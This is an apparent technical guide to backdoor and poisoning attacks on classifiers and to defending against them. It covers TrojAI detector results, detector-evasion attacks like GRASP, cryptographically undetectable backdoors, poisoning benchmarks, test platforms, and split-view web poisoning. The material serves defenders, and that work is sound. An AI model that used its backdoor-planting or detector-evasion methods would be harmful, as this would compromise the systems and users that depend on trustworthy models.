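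An attacker who knows about these searches can prepare for them. The searches follow gradients, so they depend on the model's output changing in a way that guides them as the mark approaches the true trigger. The Indiana University team designed an attack called GRASP that alters how the output changes near the trigger. It evaded gradient-based detectors while the backdoor still worked.

### Results on traffic signs

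Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the program, according to Reese and colleagues, especially once models became large. These are its AUCs in the image-classification rounds:

| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | not listed | not listed |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
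| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | not listed | 0.86 | not listed |

An AUC of 0.91 means that in 9% of pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, the detector rates the clean model as more suspicious. With 100 test models, the margin of error is about ±0.06, so the small differences between the leading results may be due to chance. The Indiana detector's cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, about nine times as bad as answering 50% every time. It ranked models better than chance but assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

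Ninety-six submitted detectors from six teams met the testers' standard for further analysis in September 2022, with an average AUC of 0.92. The testers then examined which models these detectors misclassified. The detectors found whole-image filters more easily than polygons, although the testers had included filters to challenge methods that look for compact patches. Accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a filter. The average results are therefore too optimistic for a developer worried about a small stamp.

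The detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes, judging 76% of them correctly compared with 87% of the rest. This fits one of the program's general lessons, that a network much larger than its task requires has spare capacity that can hide a backdoor. Backdoors may be particularly hard to detect in a large network that only sorts products into sound and defective, though the program did not test that directly.

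The accuracy of some detectors also depended heavily on the network design. One team's detectors correctly classified about 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 67% of MobileNet models. These comparisons are rough because each round sampled a tiny part of the possible settings. In the February 2021 round, about 300 models represented some 900 million combinations. For that round, Reese and colleagues reach opposite conclusions in two places about whether a higher share of poisoned training images made a backdoor harder or easier to find.

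### Detectors that fit one round too well

A detector can score well because it has learned the quirks of the testers' simulated models. To check for this, the testers compared each detector's results on the published models and the hidden ones. In the February 2021 round, an early detector from the Purdue group did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. A later version did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it relied less on memorized details. Detectors did not score much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

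The testers also ran detectors from each of three consecutive image rounds on models from the other two. Many did well only on the round they were built for. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. SRI's best detectors for February 2021 did not do well on the two earlier rounds. The Purdue group did better over time, and some of its last detectors worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

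All of these models were image classifiers from the same program, so a hospital should expect a larger drop when it applies a detector built for traffic-sign models to an X-ray classifier. Before trusting a detector, a developer should run it on a few models of her own, some with backdoors she has planted, including weak ones. The testers tried detectors on language models with weak backdoors, which had worked too rarely to qualify for the official rounds. In a question-answering round, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. In a round with larger language models, four detectors scored perfectly on the official models, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on the weak backdoors.

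Old detectors may also stop working. The testers could not run the earlier image detectors on the September 2022 models because the detectors could not load models from a newer version of PyTorch.

### Errors that look like backdoors

False positives were a constant problem. If a model often mistakes one kind of sign for another, a search will easily find a small mark that causes that mistake, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to make a model fail, cause similar trouble because the same alteration sometimes works on many images. When a detector finds such a patch, the patch's effect alone doesn't show whether the weakness came from poisoning. Reese and colleagues, for example, found natural trojans in clean models.

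The testers tried to limit these confusions by training their models to be accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples. They set aside thousands of models that missed the accuracy standard or weren't needed. A supplier's ordinary model may be less accurate and may not have been trained for robustness, so detectors could raise more false alarms on it than they did in the program.

Teams added filters to reject false triggers. Ex-Ray, from the Purdue team, takes clean images of two classes and looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two groups, also swap the model's predictions. These neurons capture the ordinary difference between the classes. If a suspected trigger works mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

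Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. Backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector flags 85% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 models have backdoors, it flags 425 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, so 89% of its alarms are correct. If only ten have backdoors, it flags eight or nine of those and 99 clean models, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. In that case, an alarm is a good reason to investigate the model but weak grounds for accusing the supplier.

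A reconstructed trigger can help with that investigation. The developer can add it to images the search did not use, check whether it works from every source class, and run an equally thorough search on a comparable clean model. She may also recognize what the trigger depicts. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed 16 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. With FEUD, a method from a TrojAI test team, 92% recognized a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley, but only 5% recognized wood grain or elephant skin applied as a style, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. FEUD still had the second-highest average in the competition.

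### Incomplete removal

A buyer may want to repair a suspicious model instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored such repairs by a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × Accuracy_after / Accuracy_before

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy means clean accuracy. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so the score shows only how much accuracy the repair preserved. In the image-classification round for repairs, which had 24 hidden models, the results included these:

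| Method | Attack success afterward | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(Reese and colleagues also give 0.97 for the last method, but the other columns imply about 0.94.)

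The first method left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so repairing a model that may have nothing wrong with it is risky. The other two methods, both from SRI, leave the model's weights unchanged and use a second network to compare the model's internal values for each new image with those for 300 reference images. The researchers trained this network on 288 similar traffic-sign models, half of them with known backdoors, so a buyer with one unfamiliar model could not expect the same result. In a related test, replacing the reference images with ones from a different domain raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

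Fidelity can also hide an important choice, because very different repairs can get the same score. Fidelity is 0.8 for a repair that lowers attack success from 100% to 20% with no loss of accuracy, and also for one that eliminates the attack but reduces accuracy by a fifth. A developer of traffic-sign software might reject both repairs and discard the model.

Some attacks still worked even in the best result, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure what remains. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. They recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before deployment in critical systems. They also advise organizations to check where data and models come from, filter inputs, and monitor the model in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

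Their report suggests inspecting models with a quick weight analysis first, then running trigger inversion on the ones that look suspicious. This saves computing time, but if the weight analysis misses a backdoor, that model never goes through trigger inversion. A buyer with only one or two models can reasonably run both methods on each.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

TrojAI's detectors look for traces that known kinds of backdoor leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

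Formally, the trainer uses two algorithms. The first produces a classifier h̃ and a key. The second takes any input x and the key and returns a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The two classes are +1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

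Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main versions of their result. The first works for any classifier, but only against a tester who can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. In an image, those details could be the last binary digit of each pixel value, where nobody would notice a change. To find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, the tester would have to forge a signature. Someone who can read the weights might still find the part of the network that checks signatures.

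The other version holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof covers particular kinds of learning in which many of the network's weights are random and stay fixed, such as random Fourier features and a similar network with one hidden layer. It does not cover the deep convolutional networks that most image classifiers use. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, as much of modern cryptography does.

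If the theorem's assumptions hold, a clean result can't rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled trainer, and better detectors won't change that. Trigger inversion may still find an ordinary polygon trigger.

An attacker who only contributes images can't use either construction, because the developer's own software generates the random numbers and computes the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted by poisoning alone to be detectable, since existing statistical methods can often find the traces that poisoned data leave.

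Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a related proof for changed-label attacks. Let V(x) be the attacker's rule, equal to 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. If poisoning succeeds, ordinary training has learned this rule from a certain number of labeled examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and obtain her own version of the rule, h_S, with

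Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

where ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's backdoor fails and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it goes off by mistake. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't enter the model through poisoned labels, and any rule that can enter that way is one the defender could learn too.

The proof requires the defender to have examples of the trigger, which is a large practical limitation because a buyer with a finished model usually has none. It covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attacks that optimize the poisoned images themselves, as many clean-label methods do. Kaneko's experiments are on language models.

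For outsourced training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several precautions that don't depend on detecting a backdoor. A client could briefly retrain the model on her own data, but their signature-based backdoor can survive this. She could add random noise to every input, but this works only if she knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and it may reduce accuracy. For stronger protection, she could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the training company ran the agreed procedure with them. Such proofs still take far more computation than the training alone. They also require the client to specify the procedure in advance, which she may be unable to do if she hired the company for its expertise.

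## What 3,000 experiments showed about defenses

If a classifier learns the planted mark in a simulated attack, the developer can add a defense and run the attack again. Researchers have published well over a hundred defenses against backdoors, and most did well in the papers that introduced them. Large re-tests have since found that many either work only on small images or stop the attack only by ruining the classifier's accuracy.

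Some defenses clean the data before the final training run, some change the training itself, and others repair the finished model. *BackdoorBench* adds a fourth group, which screens incoming images once the model is in use. Someone who downloads a finished model can usually only repair it or screen the images it receives.

### Finding the poisoned images

Activation clustering looks for changed-label poison and needs no trusted data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network puts a real speed-limit sign and a stamped stop sign in the same class for different reasons, and that this difference should show up in the network's features.

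The developer first trains a network on the suspect data, then passes every training image through it and records the output of the last hidden layer. For each class, she compresses each image's output to about ten numbers and divides the images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

K-means splits even a clean class into two groups, so the tester still has to judge whether either group is poisoned. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. In the original tests, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while in most poisoned classes the smaller group's share of the images matched the share that was poisoned. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it classifies those images. If it assigns more of them to one other class than to their labeled class, the group is probably poisoned.

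In the mushroom example, suppose the training set has 5,000 correctly labeled images of the edible species, plus the 500 stamped images with false labels. The method should divide these images into groups of about 5,000 and 500. A network trained without the 500 stamped images would classify most of them as the poisonous species, which also reveals their true class.

On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%. On traffic signs, the accuracy was 100% when 15% or 33% of the target class was poisoned. The researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less, so the traffic-sign results don't cover small poisoning budgets.

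The second check can miss clean-label attacks. A marked image of a real edible mushroom has the correct label, so a new network would probably classify it as edible and the check would clear it.

Spectral signatures, another early method, gives each image a score instead of forming groups. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also begin by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they subtract the average features R̄ from each image's features R(x_i) and find the direction v in which the results vary most. The score is

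τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

A group of poisoned images with unusual features stretches the spread of the class's features in one direction, so those images tend to get the highest scores. The developer guesses an upper limit for the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains from random weights. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. After removal and retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network.

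The guess has a cost. With a limit of 250, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to eliminate at most 250 poisoned ones. Small budgets are also harder to detect. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups reliably if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where μ_D and μ_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires a squared distance of 120σ² when 5% of the class is poisoned, but 1,200σ² when 0.5% is. The method may still work at shorter distances, without the guarantee.

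Results for very small marks conflict. Tran and colleagues included single-pixel marks in their successful tests, but *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where the features of clean and poisoned images do not separate well. A developer can settle the question for her own data because her simulation logs which images she poisoned. She can count how many the filter caught and compare the retrained model with one trained after perfect filtering, as in Armory.

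### Resisting poison during training

EPIC removes images while the network is training. It periodically groups images with similar gradients, drops the ones that are isolated from the rest, and continues training on what remains. It doesn't require trusted images or an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested EPIC against the *Witches' Brew* attack on CIFAR-10, with 500 poison images and training from random weights. EPIC lowered the attack success rate from 75–100% to 5–10%. It discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, but these included fewer than 60 of the 500 poison images. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 200.

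EPIC was therefore worse than chance at finding poison but still stopped most attacks. Perhaps a few poison images are responsible for most of the attack's effect and EPIC removes those, or perhaps training on a much smaller set disrupts the attack. A developer can test the second explanation by discarding 20,000 random images and retraining.

### Repairing the finished model

Fine-pruning starts from a model that may already have a backdoor. The developer runs trusted clean images through it and notes which neurons stay almost inactive. She removes these one by one until accuracy on a trusted test set falls to a limit she chose, then trains the remaining network further on trusted images. The idea is that some of the inactive neurons respond only to the mark, as the sticker neurons did in the BadNets traffic-sign network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues object that the method lowers accuracy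 and needs trusted data that may be expensive to collect.

Defenses that retrain a poisoned network on trusted images can work better against heavy poisoning than against moderate poisoning. *BackdoorBench* tested fine-pruning and three other such methods with a trusted set equal to 5% of the training data, at poisoning shares from 0.1% to 10%. As the share increased, the attack success rate after retraining first rose, then fell sharply. The proposed explanation is that a moderately poisoned network already fits the trusted images, so retraining hardly changes its weights. In one clean-label attack, the network classified 99% of the trusted images correctly before retraining at 5% poisoning but 92% at 10%, which left more errors for retraining to correct. The 10% case is extreme because it poisons every image in the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10.

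Most defenses that filter out poisoned images showed the opposite pattern, in which more attacks succeeded as the share of poisoned images rose. A developer who tests only at 10% could therefore overrate a repair method and underrate a filter. She should test at the smallest share at which the attack succeeded against her undefended pipeline, and at larger shares too.

### What the published tests leave out

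*SoK*, the November 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, provides the most useful evidence for choosing a defense. It covers 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 60% of the defenses act on a finished model, a third act during training, and fewer than 5% clean the data before training.

More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most papers used visible marks with changed labels, and only about 5% reported running time. Most also didn't discuss how the defense affects a clean model.

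Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The five attacks were the BadNets stamp, a blended overlay, the WaNet warp, Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which uses a computed pattern. They poisoned 0, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20% of the training data.

Abad and colleagues report more than 3,000 experiments and count 2,798 of them as successful. That count excludes runs that timed out and all runs of two trigger-inversion tools, Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time. The paper gives the number of defenses as 16 in some places and 15 in others. Its list names 16, but I-BAU and BAN share a line, which probably explains the lower count.

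### Small images and ImageNet

The table shows some of the results, in percent, averaged over networks and attacks. With no attack or defense, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defense | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no poison | CIFAR-100 accuracy / attack success, 5% poison | ImageNet accuracy, no poison | ImageNet accuracy / attack success, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
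| Metasift (cleans data) | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| Spectral signatures (cleans data) | 69.1 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 0.1 | 15.5 / 97.7 |
| *Trap and Replace* (during training) | 55.3 | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.7 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| PDB (during training) | 71.6 | 62.2 / 22.0 | no result | no result |
| NAD (repairs the model) | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU (repairs the model) | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
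| BadExpert (screens images in use) | 82.4 | 82.2 / 87.9 | 78.7 | 76.9 / 69.0 |

(Some averages leave out failed runs, which may be why BadExpert's accuracy is higher than the undefended average.)

PDB and NAD gave the best combination of accuracy and protection on the smaller images. On ImageNet, NAD reduced the networks' accuracy to about that of random guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB did not finish within the time limit. With I-BAU, attacks on ImageNet succeeded only 4.4% of the time, but the defended networks classified fewer than 2% of ordinary images correctly.

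Metasift was the only defense that kept accuracy high and attack success near zero on ImageNet. However, this result supports Metasift only against the stamp, overlay and warp attacks, all with changed labels, because *Narcissus* and AdvDoor rarely worked on ImageNet even without a defense. *Narcissus* can poison only the target class, and one ImageNet class is about 0.1% of the data, so it had little chance of working.

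Metasift also left the CIFAR-100 classifiers only about 12% accurate. According to Han and colleagues, it selects a supposedly clean subset of the data, which contains 1,000 images unless the user changes the size. If the CIFAR-100 networks trained on only 1,000 images, they had about ten per class, which could explain the low accuracy. The good ImageNet result would then be hard to explain, unless those networks had already learned the classes from other data. Han and colleagues also used Metasift to discard the 1,000 most suspicious CIFAR-10 images, and it caught at most 105 of 500 clean-label poison images on average.

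Abad and colleagues ran all the defenses with their default settings for fairness, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. A developer who adjusts NAD to large photographs may get much better results, but the tests show that she can't assume a defense designed for small images will work on hers.

### Networks, attacks and repeated runs

Defenses also behaved differently on the vision transformer. *Trap and Replace* (2022) is designed to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, which the developer then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it held attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, which had 63% accuracy, but only to about 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, many defenses that preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy seriously reduced the transformer's. On ImageNet, however, Abad and colleagues judged the transformer the most usable of the four networks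 when paired with Metasift, with high accuracy and attack success near zero.

These differences may not come from the design alone, because the undefended transformer already reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72 to 79% for the others. Still, a developer who replaces an older network with a transformer should test her defense again.

A defense's success against one attack did not reliably predict its success against another. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the success rates of simple marks to 1% or less, but *Narcissus* was much harder to stop. Metasift and a repair method called AIBD suppressed it only by lowering accuracy to single digits. *Trap and Replace* held its success rate to 22%, with accuracy at 53%. One data-cleaning method left even the BadNets stamp working 93.8% of the time, so a developer can't skip testing simple attacks just because her defense stopped a harder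 one.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one test, BadNets at 0.5% on CIFAR-100, ten times for each defense. Accuracy stayed stable for most defenses, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A tester who tries a dozen defenses once each therefore needs to rerun the best one with new random seeds, as with the best of many trigger patterns.

### What a defense costs when nobody attacks

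In the zero-poison condition, the developer applies the defense to unpoisoned data. Most models will probably never face a poisoning attack, but every model trained with the defense bears its cost. The condition is a second control. Together with the original control model, it makes a set of four, shown here with invented results for the mushroom classifier:

| Invented results | Clean accuracy | Marked source-class images assigned to the target class |
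|---|---|---|
| No poison, no defense | 94.1% | 2% |
| No poison, defense | 90.1% | 3% |
| Poison, no defense | 93.9% | 87% |
| Poison, defense | 90.3% | 8% |

The defense removes most of the backdoor. The defended poisoned model still makes the attacker's intended mistake 8% of the time, but poisoning accounts for only five percentage points of that, because the defended clean model makes the same mistake 3% of the time. The defense also lowers accuracy by four percentage points, which means 400 more errors in every 10,000 images, with or without an attacker. Whether it is worth using depends on how likely an attack is and how harmful each kind of error would be.

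Without a no-poison condition, the developer might blame the poison for damage that the defense caused. In the CIFAR-100 tests, accuracy after I-BAU was 39.6% with no poison and 38.6% with 5% poison, so nearly all the loss came from the defense.

The ImageNet results also show that the attack success rate means little once a classifier has collapsed. With no poison, and therefore no backdoor, the rate still averaged 50% for NAD and 62.5% for another defense, Reback. Both defenses left accuracy at 0.1%, as would happen if a network gave the same answer to every image. Such a network has an attack success rate of 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise, so an average over several runs can fall anywhere in between.

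Maintaining accuracy on unpoisoned data is not enough either. The defense from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* kept accuracy at 69.7% on unpoisoned ImageNet data, about the same as with no defense, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned. An attacker who only wanted to disable that classifier would have succeeded because of the defense.

### BackdoorBench as a shared test suite

A developer doesn't have to write every attack and defense herself. *BackdoorBench*, which appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in August 2025, covers 20 attacks and 32 defenses and reports 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defense. In November 2025, the BackdoorBench code page listed only 16 attacks and 28 defenses. The project also has a public leaderboard and offers poisoned data sets and backdoored models for download, which a developer could use to check that a detector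 works before she applies it to her own model.

Its practical limits are considerable. The images in the four data sets are at most 64 by 64 pixels. The license forbids commercial use, so a company would need permission to run the code. The installation instructions specify Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in 2024. The five poisoning rates in the main comparison are all above zero, so developers have to add a test without poisoned data themselves.

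Even among these small images, most defenses did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler collections. The blended overlay from 2017 remained hard to remove on all four data sets, but most defenses easily removed the BadNets stamp, so a test that uses only the stamp is easy to pass.

The suite also measures how many marked images the defended model assigns to their true class. A defense can keep the model from classifying a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the model may still classify it as a yield sign. Defended models recovered the true class least often on the datasets with the most classes.

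One of its summary scores needs care. The defense effectiveness rate is

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1) / 2

where ΔASR and ΔAcc are the drops in attack success and clean accuracy. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. As with TrojAI's fidelity score, very different defenses can get the same result. One that eliminates a perfect attack but cuts accuracy from 90% to 30% scores 0.7, as does one that lowers attack success from 100% to 60% at no cost in accuracy.

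### SAGE and a few confirmed examples

Most filters either use no confirmed examples or require a large set of images known to be clean. SAGE (Han and colleagues, 2026) needs only a few images, but some must be confirmed as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the standard set was 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

The developer first trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class get similar features. She then compares every image x in the suspect data with the confirmed images x_j and calculates

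g(x) = Σ exp(τ·s(x, x_j))·g_j / Σ exp(τ·s(x, x_j))

Here s measures the similarity of two images' features, g_j is 1 for confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. The result is a weighted share of poison among the similar examples, and SAGE removes the image if that share is 0.5 or more. Filtering 50,000 images took four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, three of which aim at a single target image. When those three placed 500 poison images in CIFAR-10, SAGE caught at least 480 of them on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The success rate of *Bullseye Polytope* fell from 95–100% to 0%, and that of *Witches' Brew* fell from 75–100% to 5% or less. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the true rate behind a 0% result could be as high as 14%. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate of *Bullseye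 Polytope* fell from 30% to 10%, but this drop from six trials to two could be chance.

Results against backdoors were less complete. The other four attacks were *Narcissus* and three versions of Wicked Oddities, which selects the target-class images to mark instead of choosing them at random. Each poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
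| *Narcissus* | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets stamp | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended overlay | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG pattern | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

Activation clustering stopped *Narcissus* but had no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE weakened all four and kept accuracy above 92%, though the overlay still worked almost half the time. A competing filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of the three Wicked Oddities attacks to about 10% or less, but left the classifiers only 46 to 55% accurate.

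The accuracy figures for *Witches' Brew* lack a control. Accuracy was about 95% without a defense, 90% after SAGE removed fewer than 900 images, and about 90% after another filter, Deep k-NN, removed fewer than 250. Losing 0.5% of the training images is unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so the defended and undefended networks may have differed in some other way. Retraining after removing a few hundred random images would show how much of the loss comes from filtering.

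In practice, finding the first two poisoned images is the hard part. If 1% of a training set is poisoned, an inspector who never made a mistake would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poison images of this type. At that rate, an inspector would have to check about 1,400.

A simulation can hide this difficulty because the developer already knows which images she poisoned. If she takes two from her log, she is testing SAGE with information she would not have in a real attack. She should give the poisoned set to her usual reviewers and use only the images they find. She also needs to check that the features suit her images, since Han and colleagues warn that a network trained on everyday photographs may not separate poisoned from clean medical images.

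### Attackers who know the defense

All these results come from fixed attacks. An attacker who knows which defense the developer uses may do better than any of these attacks. About 58% of the papers in the survey considered such an attacker, while Han and colleagues leave testing SAGE against one to future work.

The developer should assume that attackers know the details of any published defense. She can combine such a defense with controls that don't depend on detecting poisoned images, such as limiting how many images any one supplier can contribute and keeping an older model to return to.

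## Using simulation results in model validation: Dioptra, NIST guidance and the EU AI Act

Before releasing a classifier, a developer usually checks that its accuracy is above some minimum. She can use simulated attacks the same way if she decides beforehand which attacks to run, how many images the attacker may alter, and what attack success rate would stop the release. She also needs to record enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

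### Recording a test with Dioptra

NIST built Dioptra, a free test platform, for experiments like these. Its open-source development began in 2022 and it left alpha in July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Release 1.1.0, listed in May 2026, appears to be the latest.

Dioptra organizes experiments. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, the developer describes an experiment in a simple text file that combines components, and a plugin system lets her import existing Python packages. She can therefore use attack code from a library such as ART. One component might load the mushroom images, another stamp them, a third train the network and a fourth score it. She can start runs from a web page or a script.

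Dioptra automatically takes a snapshot of the resources behind each experiment and keeps a full history of experiments and their inputs. If the developer rewrites her stamping function in June, she should still be able to repeat the March test with the March version. She can also use the history to show that she set the limit for attack success before seeing any results, provided she entered it before the first run.

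Dioptra can only record what passes through it. If a training script sets its own random seed, or reads images from a shared folder that changes every week, a snapshot of the code isn't enough to repeat the run. The developer should make the seed an input to the experiment and store a cryptographic hash of every training image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel produces a different hash.

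NIST's *Motivation* page names poisoning as one of three broad types of attack on classifiers. It says Dioptra is modular because attacks, defenses, networks and data sets can be combined in a huge number of ways. Even a small test of two attacks at three budgets, with five trainings each, takes 30 runs. Repeating those runs with a defense brings the total to 60, and adding a second network design brings it to 120. Because the components are separate, the developer can swap one and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged.

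NIST expects developers to use Dioptra throughout development, buyers when acquiring a model, and auditors for compliance checks. A buyer who has only the finished model could ask the supplier for the experiment and its history. An auditor could check that the control model had the same settings as the poisoned ones and repeat a few of the training runs.

Dioptra 1.1.0 has user accounts, but NIST still lists access controls as "coming soon". A company that keeps poisoned images and backdoored models in Dioptra should therefore run it on a system that production training jobs can't reach.

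### HEART covers attacks at test time

HEART is a version of ART for the US Defense Department, and its documented attacks do not include poisoning. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* page describes three modules, for attacks, models and measurements. The attack module generates adversarial examples, which target a model that has already been trained. The HEART documentation calls the library a curated subset of ART and classifies the attack methods by whether they could work in the physical world, how they alter the input, and how much the attacker knows about the model.

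A classifier could therefore pass every HEART test and still learn a planted stamp the next time someone trains it. HEART may help with one part of a poisoning test, the search for marks that already fool the control model. The developer needs ART or her own code to simulate the poisoning. HEART is most useful to test engineers in defense projects, who get guides, an interface for people who write little code, and compatibility with the other tools in the department's JATIC project.

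### Setting the budget from the data supply

A realistic poisoning budget depends on how images reach the training set. For each source, the developer needs to find out who can add or alter images, how many one person could change before anyone noticed, and who assigns the labels. Suppose the 50,000 images for the mushroom classifier come from three places:

| Invented data source | Images | Who labels them | What one dishonest person could do |
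|---|---|---|---|
| Museum photographs, stored with hashes since 2019 | 38,000 | Museum mycologists | Nothing without changing a hash |
| Uploads from app users | 5,000 | Company mycologists | Add up to 50 images, without control of the labels |
| Agency photographs | 7,000 | A contractor, whose employees each crop and label batches of 500 | Alter and relabel up to 500 images |

The contractor's employee is the most dangerous attacker because he handles both the pictures and the labels. The developer should simulate a changed-label attack by the employee with 500 images and a clean-label attack by the app user with 50. She should also test smaller numbers, since a typical user might upload only five pictures and an employee might alter only a few to avoid notice.

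These figures are based on the assumption that each attacker works alone. The cap of 50 uploads does little to limit a person who can open ten accounts. The museum's hashes reveal changes made since 2019 but not earlier tampering.

In a system that keeps learning from new data, the budget has to cover a series of updates. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, but list documented cases involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In each case, attackers supplied bad data after the first release and relied on the system to learn from it. None of these was an image classifier, but the clinic that retrains on new X-rays every week is exposed in the same way. An attacker who can add five images a week has a budget of 260 after a year.

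### What an outsider can alter for $60

The number is harder to estimate for pictures from the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of several large collections an outsider could take over. Such collections often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and those who later download from it see different images.

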